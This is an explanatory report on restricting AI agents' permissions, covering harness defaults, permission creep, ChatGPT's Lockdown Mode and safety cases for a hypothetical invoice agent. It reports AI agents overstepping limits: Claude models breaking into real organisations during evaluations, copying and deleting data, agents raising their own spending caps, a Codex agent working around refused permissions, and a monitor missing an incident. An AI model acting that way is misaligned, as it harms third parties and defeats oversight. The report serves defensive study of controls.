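| The model obeyed an injected instruction | 21 |
| A safeguard in the harness failed | 147 |
| The harness's fixed rules were too loose or too strict | 130 |
| The user had let the agent act without asking | 80 |
| The approval prompt did not show what the action would do | 31 |

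A report can have several causes. The last two rows together cover 105 reports, so automatic or uninformed approval played a part in 36% of all reports.

Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that skipping approval adds little risk, because they cover different products and periods, and nobody files a report when a prompt stops a bad command. The reports are more useful for understanding how damage happens than for estimating how often it does.

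Few of the reported incidents involve prompt injection. Far more involve a model that did the wrong thing on its own, such as deleting files when the user had asked it to archive them. Reckless behavior by the model therefore seems to deserve at least as much of a deployer's attention as attacks do, although people whose data is quietly stolen may never find out and report it. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, users could not fully recover what they had lost.

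The harness contributed to 218 reports, compared with 105 for the user. In 77 reports, the agent could use the shell to get around the rules on the harness's own tools. For example, an agent that could not open a file with the reading tool printed its contents with `cat`.

### Restrictions that are off by default

Besides running trials on six harnesses, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 40 to find out which restrictions exist. They checked each for ten mechanisms, using the documentation and source code available at the end of August 2026. Three models and two researchers independently rated every combination of harness and mechanism, and at least three of the five agreed on 382 of the 400.

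They confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 combinations and was absent in 83, but could not settle the other 112. Of the 205, 109 are off until the user turns them on. That count includes auto-approval, the one mechanism of the ten for which off is the safe setting. Without it, about half of the confirmed restrictions are off by default: 83 of 175 (47%), or 81 of 153 (53%) if audit logs, which record actions without restricting them, are also excluded.

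The defaults differ a lot between mechanisms. Thirty-one harnesses have a read-only mode, but it is off by default in 30 of them, which is understandable in a product meant for editing code. Permissions for external tools are on by default in 22 of the 29 harnesses that have them. Zhu and colleagues could confirm a filter for injected instructions in only four harnesses.

Closed-source harnesses account for most of the unsettled cases. Public material was not enough to settle 69 of their 130 combinations, compared with 43 of 270 for open-source harnesses. A company that buys a closed-source harness may have to ask the vendor about a restriction or test it itself.

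The permission setting shown on the screen may also differ from what the harness does. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes tests of five commercial agents in late May and early June. With Claude set to "Needs approval", a reviewing model sometimes approved an action without telling the user. In one case it let Claude create an email draft, which is fairly harmless, but the user had asked to decide. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not choose to see every request.

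### What developers restrict, and why they hold back

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who build agent products. Many already use the restrictions described in earlier sections. Some make the agent ask for confirmation before it deletes anything, and others give it only narrow tools or limit its data access to what its user may see. Fifteen made their agents more predictable with fixed workflows, set actions or restricted outputs. One developer's agent never combines a confidential sales database with Google Search, a restriction that follows the same reasoning as the lethal trifecta.

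Their reasons for not going further were mostly practical:

- Engineering cost came up in 22 of the 35 interviews. Each control makes a complicated system more complicated, and someone has to maintain it as attacks change.
- Twelve developers described a loss of performance. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".
- Nine had put off safeguards because of time pressure, especially when models and products changed faster than the team could evaluate new controls.

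Fifteen developers also described having limited responsibility for risks, for instance when another team had built the vulnerable component. These counts include only developers who raised a subject in an hour-long interview, so they are a rough guide to how common each reason is. All the developers worked at one company and had already tried to reduce risks in their products, so teams elsewhere may restrict their agents less.

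Salerno and colleagues conducted 18 interviews with people who use coding agents and a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Nearly all the practitioners (98.1%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 82.2% were more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment. Majorities said they would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%), email or other personal information (58.9%), or administrator rights (56.1%). By that standard, most would refuse to give the invoice agent access to its inbox, though they were thinking of coding assistants, which seldom need an inbox.

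Their reported behaviour was less strict. About a fifth approved requests by default, a third skimmed them, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some work would not read the generated code and would only test whether it ran. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third had become less careful, because people tend to describe themselves favourably.

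One interviewee refused several permission requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued the work another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

Organisations report handing over more decisions too. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year ago. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the survey covered 10 markets and came from Illumio, a security vendor that benefits if companies worry about this. Some of the 70% may have replaced a person's approval with a better control. But when respondents named their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent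 may do, making it the least common choice, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

### Permission creep

Permission creep is the gradual widening of what an agent may do, often through small exceptions. A restriction blocks a legitimate task, someone loosens it to get the task done, and the looser setting stays in place. In one case from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off delete protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

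When a command fails inside a sandbox, some harnesses offer to run it again without one, and repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether. Complaints help expose mistakes in a list of permitted actions, but they also create pressure to lengthen it, because users complain when an action is blocked and not when the agent keeps a permission it no longer needs.

Some evidence suggests that permissions widen with time. Anthropic reported that the share of Claude Code users with a handwritten allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. An earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions. Neither figure proves that individual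 users loosened their settings, since those who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may have stopped using it early on.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have stopped approving each action and instead watched the work, stepping in when needed. This can catch a coding mistake that takes time to cause harm, but it is little help with a payment that takes effect immediately.

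Organisations seem to have the same difficulty tightening permissions later. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, told Zorz that organisations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". His company has an interest in saying so, but his explanation that no one wants to disrupt a useful workflow matches what the IBM developers described.

In the laboratory trials that Zhu and colleagues ran, no user could turn off a restriction. In everyday use, people have a strong reason to disable network isolation, which prevented a lot of useful work in the trials. Path limits prevented almost none, so users are more likely to leave them on. If users tend to remove the restrictions that get in their way, the disruptive ones will protect real agents less than the trials suggest.

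Permission creep should be easier to prevent when users cannot remove the restrictions that annoy them. Claude Code administrators can pin a default permission mode for a whole organisation. In auto mode, the harness also ignores allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

At the invoice company, a clerk with an urgent bill from a new supplier might ask to have the check on payees lifted for an afternoon. The company could instead verify the supplier's bank details by phone, add the supplier to the ledger, and keep the check in place. If it does have to lift the check, the exception should expire automatically that evening.

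## Cases in which access was cut because of a known flaw

A few companies cut their agents' access because of a flaw they could not repair, while many users were giving their agents more. The best documented case is Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI introduced because of prompt injection. It gives people who can't accept the risk a version of ChatGPT with fewer tools. OpenAI trains the model itself, so unlike most deployers it can work on the flaw directly, but it still calls prompt injection a challenging research problem.

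### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February for business, education and healthcare customers. OpenAI intended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and thought most users didn't need it. On 4 June it began extending the setting to personal accounts, including free ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. The setting is optional on every type of account.

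OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists the features that the setting limits or disables:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | What the user can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live web browsing | Saved copies of pages only | Search those copies, which may be stale or missing |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them, or fetch them from the web | Upload images and generate new ones |
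| Deep research, which compiles long reports from the web | Off | Ask ordinary questions |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online | Off | Carry out the steps by hand |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | The user cannot approve it | Write and edit the code |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off | Analyse files uploaded by hand |

On personal accounts, the setting also stops ChatGPT from accessing outside services live or making changes through connected apps when doing so would conflict with the setting's protections. It disables shopping agents and the Finances feature entirely.

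The Next Web judges that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful when its access is cut. Someone who mainly drafts text from uploaded files should lose little. Zhu and colleagues saw a similarly uneven loss when they cut coding agents off from the network.

Browsing is limited because requesting a web page can send data out. Suppose an employee uploads a contract and asks ChatGPT to compare it with advice on a website. The site contains hidden instructions to open an address on the attacker's server, with the contract price written into the address. With live browsing, the request goes to that server, which can record the price even if it sends back an empty page. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can only look for the address among saved pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network and the attacker's server receives nothing. Loading an image can leak data in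 the same way.

Under Meta's Rule of Two, Lockdown Mode removes external communication but leaves the agent with access to private data and untrusted text. The model can still read an injected instruction and act on it within the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that hidden text in a saved page or an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and make its answer wrong. In the contract example, the employee may get bad advice about the price even though the attacker doesn't learn it.

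OpenAI doesn't promise that leaks are impossible either. In February it described the setting as deterministic, and it switched some features off entirely because it could not give strong guarantees about them. On its help page, OpenAI is more cautious about the product as a whole and warns of risk from "enabled Apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities, or newly discovered techniques". The two statements are compatible because the features that remain on could still leak data, even though the disabled ones can't.

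ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode leaves open some routes that are easy to overlook. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, so a developer who turns it on in ChatGPT may still be running another agent with an open connection. It also doesn't affect ChatGPT's memory, so if injected text entered memory during a locked chat, it might influence a later chat in which the user had turned the protection off.

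On a personal account, a user can turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat by selecting its label in the message box and disabling the setting. This makes the protection easy to give up whenever it gets in the way, but the exception covers only that conversation, which is better than the open-ended exceptions that cause permission creep. The Next Web also reports that Lockdown Mode and Developer Mode cannot be on together, so turning on Developer Mode disables Lockdown Mode.

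### Exceptions for administrators, and the Elevated Risk labels

In workspaces with an administrator, the administrator chooses which connected apps, and which actions within each app, people in Lockdown Mode may use. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically switch off every app in these workspaces because many organisations depend on them. If another role gives someone a capability that the Lockdown Mode role restricts, the restriction takes precedence, and only a workspace owner can restore access by removing the person from the Lockdown Mode role.

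OpenAI advises administrators not to allow any action in an app they don't trust, or any write action in a trusted app if an outsider might see the result. Its lowest risk rating is medium, which covers reading from a trusted app and writing to one where only trusted people can see the change.

This ranking makes sense for preventing data theft, since a comment on a public software project can carry a secret to an attacker, while a note in a private calendar can't. But it depends only on who can see an action's effect, however much damage the action does. Deleting a company's customer records might be invisible to outsiders, and would then fall in the medium category. An administrator who is worried about recklessness also needs to ask whether anyone could undo each action.

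OpenAI's announcement gives no date or condition for ending Lockdown Mode, though it does give a condition for removing the "Elevated Risk" labels introduced alongside it. The labels mark a few features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser whose risks the industry can't yet fully control. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the screen where a developer gives the agent internet access, with an explanation of what will change and when such access is appropriate. The developer can also use that screen to limit the agent to permitted sites.

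OpenAI will remove a label once it decides that better security has "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". It doesn't specify what test or failure rate would count as sufficient. A company that restores a feature when its label disappears adopts OpenAI's judgment about the average user, which may be too lenient for a hospital or a bank.

The labels also restrict nothing by themselves, because the person who reads them still decides whether to enable a feature. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often raised people's trust in a compromised agent. OpenAI's announcement includes no evidence on whether people who see the label enable fewer features.

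### The restriction that existed only in the prompt

Anthropic ran a series of cybersecurity tests without knowing that the most important restriction was missing. It discovered this through a search that began after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software vulnerability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that included a fourth incident the first search had missed.

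In each test, the model received a fictional scenario and instructions to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A misconfiguration had left the machines online, although the prompt stated that the model had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which had built the test environments, knew about the misconfiguration.

The known flaw was recklessness, milder forms of which Anthropic had already described in the reports it publishes with its models. The models in these tests also ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because the aim was to measure what they could do. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

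The consequences varied between models:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It copied user data and deleted records.
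- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

The false statement in the prompt seems to have made the problem worse. Mythos 5 kept concluding that the internet it could see was part of the simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to target the company, partly because the test machine could reach it. An agent may take an open connection as permission to use it, which is another reason to close connections that a task doesn't need.

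Anthropic changed its mind about how much to blame the models for the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure, because the models had been misinformed. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that it lacked authorisation, so a more accurate prompt might have restrained it, but probably would not have been enough for Mythos 5.

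Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is convincing, because the models needed the open connection to reach any of their victims. But the claim covers only these four cases, and the escape at OpenAI shows that a capable model may get out of a sealed sandbox.

A deployer can easily check for this mistake. Before the invoice company relies on `run_code` being cut off from the network, it should run a program on that machine that tries to reach an outside address. It should repeat the test whenever the configuration changes.

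### Narrower access after the damage

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that internal and external tests were running again by 31 August, under tighter rules. A test environment now has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the environment. Someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation.

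Two of the other rules deal with the model's behaviour. Prompts should express limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts that may be false. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for a solution elsewhere. These rules should reduce attempts to leave the test, and the closed network is meant to block any that still occur.

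These tests lost less than six weeks. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August, awaiting human review. The loss of realism may last longer, since some tests of hacking ability need the live internet. Access for those tests has no fixed return date and depends on whether Anthropic and the outside tester decide they can reliably detect and halt a run that strays from its permitted targets.

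That condition may be hard to meet. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there too. Monitoring can also fail. In a trial at Anthropic, a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. This supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, although that reviewer would have blocked only two of the three main incidents. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

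Newer models still need to be isolated. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models acted only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. But even a rate far below 30% would be too high for an agent with hacking tools and an open connection.

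### The agent that could change salaries

The ServiceNow case is closer to the invoice agent's work, and nobody was harmed. ServiceNow sells software for running office processes. During an internal security test in 2025, its staff persuaded an agent built for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) bases its account on an interview that the company's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, gave to *Analytics India Magazine*.

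The agent had access to a function that could write to the salary database. It was not supposed to use the function, but nothing outside the model prevented it. This seems to have been both a permissions gap and a model failure, although Cross calls it only a permissions gap. The test result depended on a model that would follow the wrong instruction and a harness that would carry it out, and the company could fix only the harness with confidence.

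Cross also concludes that someone can manipulate an agent with read access to salaries into changing them, but that can't happen if the harness enforces read-only access. The agent in the test also had write permission, although people thought of it as only reading data.

For an agent that answers questions about leave, the remedy is to remove the salary function and let it read leave balances. Employees would lose nothing that the agent was meant to provide. An agent that has to process pay rises could instead draft each change for a person to approve. Cross presents these measures as general advice and, despite the headline, doesn't report which permissions ServiceNow removed or when. The case is therefore good evidence that unused permissions are dangerous, but no evidence of how well removing them worked. ServiceNow also sells a product for supervising agents, which gives its executives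 a reason to tell such stories.

Payment limits can fail in a similar way if the agent has some control over them. Jungco (2026), in *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits*, reported in November that agents in a test could raise their own spending caps when they had access to the approval channel.

### Microsoft's risk scores

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access before an agent starts work. Microsoft's approach, announced on 19 October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), also tightens access while the agent is running. The known flaw here is general. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as writing that the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least".

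Microsoft's software looks for agents on employees' computers, where it can recognise 60 types, including Claude Code and Codex. It then gives each agent a risk score, which it keeps updating with signals from the company's identity, device, cloud and network tools. The score rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended.

The restrictions tighten as the score rises. The system might first limit the agent to read-only access. It can also hold actions with larger effects until a person approves them. At the highest scores, it isolates the agent or stops it completely.

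An agent restricted to read-only access can still give its user summaries and answers, so the restriction is less disruptive than a shutdown. But stopping a task halfway can cause problems, such as when the invoice agent has paid a supplier and can't record the payment. Reading can also do harm if the agent has already seen hostile text, because a request to read a web page can leak data. Lockdown Mode exists partly for this reason.

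A bigger weakness is that scoring offers no protection until the score rises. If a hijacked invoice agent makes one fraudulent payment that looks like its others, the money may be gone before any signal changes. Scoring should work better against harm that builds up, as when an agent tries one forbidden route after another. It may also raise false alarms when legitimate work changes suddenly, as it does in an accounts department at the end of the year.

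Microsoft combines the score with permissions that don't depend on it. According to Riley, an agent receives only the permissions a single task needs and loses them when the task ends. This addresses permission creep, because an exception ends with the job that required it. The agent can also never hold more authority than the person it works for. That rule would have protected the billing records in Hardy's compiler example. It offers less protection against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can still do a lot of harm with its user's authority.

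An agent that loses access when its task ends gets it back when another task needs it. If the agent loses access because of a high score, the access presumably returns when the score falls, but a careful company would first have someone find out why the score rose.

### Why case reports are hard to learn from

The public record makes restrictions look less effective than they are, because restrictions that work leave little to report, while failures may lead to disclosures and news stories. For example, if Lockdown Mode stopped an injected instruction from sending out an executive's files last month, the executive probably never found out.

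The known cases also exclude failures that nobody has looked for. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and its first scan missed one of the four cases. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, but few deployers have the resources or incentive to search that thoroughly.

The cases also don't establish a rate of harm. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. This figure doesn't measure the chance that an agent with an open connection will attack a real system, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have got online, and many of those may have had no working connection.

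A single case rarely shows what would have happened otherwise. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of its three models involved had stopped after recognising a real target, but warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. When its researchers later reran that model from different points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. A deployer that keeps its agent's transcripts could test a restriction similarly by replaying an incident with simulated tools, one of them removed, and counting how often the harm still occurs.

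## What a safety case can claim about removed capabilities

A deployer can learn little about its own agent from other companies' incidents. It still has to decide whether the restricted agent is safe enough to run, and it may have to justify that decision to an auditor or a customer. A safety case can help with both. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, traces the practice to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making, and notes that safety cases now appear in the safety policies of leading AI developers.

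### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and describes the three usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

For the invoice agent, a safety case might claim that a program run through `run_code` cannot send data out of the company. The evidence might be a test in which a program on the machine that runs these programs tried and failed to reach an outside address. The argument would be that a program with no connection cannot send anything. Separating the claim, evidence and argument makes mistakes easier to find. Here the test could be sound and the argument still wrong, because the machine might share a folder with another computer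 that is online.

The shared folder is a defeater, a reason that would undermine a claim if it were true. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The claim fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a method in which a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim that rests on it. Someone has to refute the defeater, change the system or argument to deal with it, or accept it as a remaining doubt.

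### Unable to cause harm, or given no means to

A safety case can argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a harm, or that the deployment gives it no means to do so. Lee and colleagues call both "capability-limited" claims. A claim is intrinsic if the limit is in the model, for example because it was trained to refuse, and control-based if the limit comes from the design of the system around it, which can restrict physical actions, access to networks and data, tools, or the kinds of input and output.

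The wording of a claim doesn't always show whether it is intrinsic or control-based. One of the paper's examples of an intrinsic claim is that a system cannot start tasks or change parameters without a human instruction. That claim is intrinsic if the model never tries to do so, but control-based if the harness starts every session and locks the settings.

When a model has a known flaw, a safety case can make only one of these two kinds of claim. The invoice agent's developer has disclosed that hostile text can hijack the model, so the company can't claim that the model is unable to misuse its tools, but it can still claim that certain kinds of misuse would fail because the harness would block the call.

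Lee and colleagues give an example of such a control-based argument, in which the system is capable of serious harm, but restrictions prevent it from using that capability, nobody will modify it so that it can, and nobody will steal the model's weights (the numbers that define it). Weight theft matters less to a company that rents its model, because a stolen copy would not come with the company's payment credentials. The company instead has to protect those credentials and the harness's settings.

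An intrinsic claim is attractive because it would hold in every deployment, but it is hard to establish. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. According to the safety case, such harm requires both the stealth of a highly skilled human and the model's awareness of its own situation, and the model lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by six outside reviewers, gives historical counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires both. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The loss involved no stealth and resulted from access to a privileged system and the failure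 of ordinary controls. A deployer can restrict that kind of access.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools. They were concerned that developers are working to add some of the abilities whose absence the case relies on, because those abilities make products more useful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents an example case for a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 and anticipates dropping the inability part from any future version.

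A control-based claim doesn't expire just because models improve, but it covers only one deployment. If a company gives the same model to its sales department with different tools, the company needs a new safety argument.

### What each tool makes possible

A deployer has to know what means an agent has before arguing that it has no means to cause a harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) provide a set of questions for identifying these means in a playbook from Apollo Research on keeping AI systems under human control. They distinguish affordances, which are the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world, from permissions, which are authorisations to use them. For instance, an agent with access to a social media site may be able to read posts but have no permission to publish them.

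For each affordance and permission, the deployer asks:

- Does the intended task need it? If not, the agent should not have it.
- What undesirable behaviour would it make possible, given the model's abilities?
- Would a narrower permission reduce that danger?
- Could the system manipulate its users into granting more, and what would stop it?

The playbook applies the questions to an agent that manages an email inbox. The agent loses internet access because the user can supply what it needs, and it loses permission to delete messages because archiving them tidies the inbox just as well. It could also be limited to seeing the current email thread and a calendar that shows when the user is busy but not why.

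This example excludes prompt injection, so a deployer whose model is vulnerable to it should ask what each permission would let an attacker do. Archiving is a safe substitute for deletion if the agent only makes mistakes, but an attacker could use it to hide a bank's fraud warning.

The invoice agent can process one invoice without access to the whole inbox or ledger. Before the model starts, the harness can match the sender to a supplier on file. It can then limit the session to that email thread and that supplier's records, and let the agent send email only to that supplier's address. A stranger who forged the sender's address would gain little, because any reply would go to the real supplier. Mail from unknown senders would go to a person, who could add genuine new suppliers to the ledger. The agent could no longer check an older thread or compare two suppliers, though most invoices shouldn't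 require either.

### The argument for the invoice agent

Suppose the company limits each session in this way and adds restrictions from earlier sections. The machine for `run_code` has no network connection, credentials or shared files. `pay_supplier` pays only accounts in the ledger, once per purchase order and at the ordered amount, and holds any other payment for a named person in the accounts department. `send_email` only fills in approved templates, which *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests as an option for a calendar agent.

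The company could then claim that, until a stated date, no email can make the agent cause more harm than the company has agreed to accept, even if the model obeys every instruction in the email. The flaw is still present in this argument. The company makes no estimate of how often the model resists an attack and assumes that it never does. The claim rests on five others, all of which have to be true:

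1. The company has listed the harms the agent could cause.
2. Each harmful action is impossible, bounded or gated.
3. The restrictions are in force.
4. No other tool gives the agent the same power.
5. These facts will stay true until the stated date.

The evidence for the list of harms is a written hazard analysis. Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method used in aviation to find accidents that arise from interactions between parts as well as from broken parts. The analyst lists the people affected and what they value, defines a possible loss for each value, and then looks for behaviour that could cause that loss. In their example, nobody attacks the agent and each tool works as intended, but a calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, and its email to colleagues reveals what the appointment is for.

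Applying the method to the invoice agent reveals a harm that the earlier list of attack routes missed. A hostile email could make the agent leave a genuine invoice unpaid, which matters to suppliers because they value being paid on time. The company can record each harm in a risk register like the one in *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), which links every capability of an agent to a risk and an example of how it might happen. A register organised by capability could miss harms that come from combining tools, so the company should complete it after the hazard analysis, not instead of it.

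The strongest defeater is a harm that nobody thought of. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case recommends that reviewers independently list possible routes to harm and compare their list with the developer's. If the reviewers' list adds nothing new, the developer has some reason to trust its own list, but it can't prove that the list is complete and should record that doubt.

An action is **impossible** if the harness always blocks it, **bounded** if the harness limits the damage it can do, and **gated** if the harness requires a person's approval first.

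| What a hostile email might cause | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment to an account outside the ledger | Impossible | The harness checks the payee |
| A payment, leak or attack through code | Impossible | The machine has no network connection or credentials |
| A leak of one supplier's data to another | Impossible | Each session covers one supplier |
| A misleading message to a supplier | Bounded | The agent can only fill in approved templates |
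| Payment for goods that never arrived | Bounded | The harness pays each order once, at the ordered amount |
| Late payment of a genuine invoice | Bounded | A separate program reports overdue invoices each day |
| Payment that doesn't match an order | Gated | A named person decides |

To test the harness, the company should send forbidden calls to it directly, as a fully hijacked model would. Attacking the model gives weaker evidence, because if the model resists, the test never reaches the restriction. A model's stated refusal is even weaker evidence. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), when GPT-5.2 refused in words under conditions that encouraged tool use, it still carried out the forbidden action 79.3% of the time. Enforcing rules outside the model reduced data leaks for all six models in the study, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. The company therefore can't assume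 that restricting a model will make it attempt fewer forbidden calls.

Formal methods can also provide evidence. Doshi and colleagues described their calendar agent in Alloy, a language for modelling software designs, and used its analyser to check every sequence of steps up to a set length. It found leaks of private data when there were no rules but none when the rules applied, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people under those rules. The analyser checked only a description of the agent, so a company using this method would still need to test the real harness.

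The gated payments are the weakest row in the table because the named person may approve a bad request, as most of Anthropic's testers did. To address this, the company can limit how much one person may release in a day and treat that full amount as a possible loss.

**The restrictions in force.** Khan and colleagues propose writing permission rules as code and logging every version, which would show an auditor what the rule was on a given day. But a correct rule on file doesn't prove that the harness applies it. Anthropic's test environments were online although everyone involved believed they were isolated, and a similar mistake is the most serious threat to the claim that the restrictions are in force. A dated test on the live system is better evidence. The company should regularly repeat the forbidden calls and the network test on the code machine, and stop the agent if any attempt succeeds.

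One structural condition for proving a harm impossible is that no remaining tool has the same power as the one removed. For each harm marked impossible, the company should go through every remaining tool, account and connected system and write down why it can't produce the same effect. As an example of deduction, Lee and colleagues say that an AI system with no external network access cannot leak sensitive data. Cutting off only the code machine's network access would not support that conclusion for the invoice agent, because the agent could still send data out with `send_email`.

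The inventory should include people, because a hijacked agent could still persuade a clerk to add an attacker's account to the ledger, for example through a note attached to a held payment. The playbook's question about manipulation is useful here. The company would answer it with the two precautions already suggested, keeping the agent's own text off the approval screen and checking bank details by phone, using a number already on file.

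The evidence that a safety case's facts will stay true is a named owner for the case, a procedure for approving changes, and a list of events that trigger a review of the argument. This evidence is easy to neglect. In the review by Lee and colleagues, at most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and management after deployment.

The main danger to the claim is an unannounced change by another company. Lee and colleagues point out that a provider may update a model without its customers' control or knowledge. Assuming the worst about the model helps, because the payee check works the same way whichever version proposes the payment. An unannounced update to the harness could be worse, since it might change the check. The company's own staff can also undermine the claim by gradually giving the agent more permissions.

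Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater. It records who raised the defeater and why, which part and version of the system it affects, how serious it is, how well the mitigation works, what risk remains, and what would require another review. The card for mistaken approvals would list the daily limit as the remaining risk, and the company would review the defeater again if the clerk approved one of the fake requests the company had planted.

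### Declaring a product "not affected"

Software suppliers already have a standard way to make a similar claim. A product often contains a component with a known flaw that attackers can't exploit in that product, and customers waste time if they treat the flaw as urgent. A supplier can use the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) to publish a short, machine-readable statement that a product is affected by a particular flaw, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation explains in StateTech (2026) that VEX shifts attention from whether a component is present to whether its vulnerability affects the product.

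*Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines five standard justifications that a supplier can add when it declares a product "not affected". The last column below applies these definitions, which were written for ordinary software, to a flaw in a model.

| Justification | Example from ordinary software | Does it carry over to a model flaw? |
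| --- | --- | --- |
| The component is not present | A product with no Java code can't have the Log4j flaw | Yes, if the agent doesn't use the flawed model |
| The vulnerable code is not present | The compiler removed the faulty function | Only if the flaw is limited to a model version the agent doesn't use |
| The product never runs the vulnerable code | It uses OpenSSL only for random numbers, which never involves the Heartbleed flaw | Rarely, because a model has no separate function for the deployer to leave unused |
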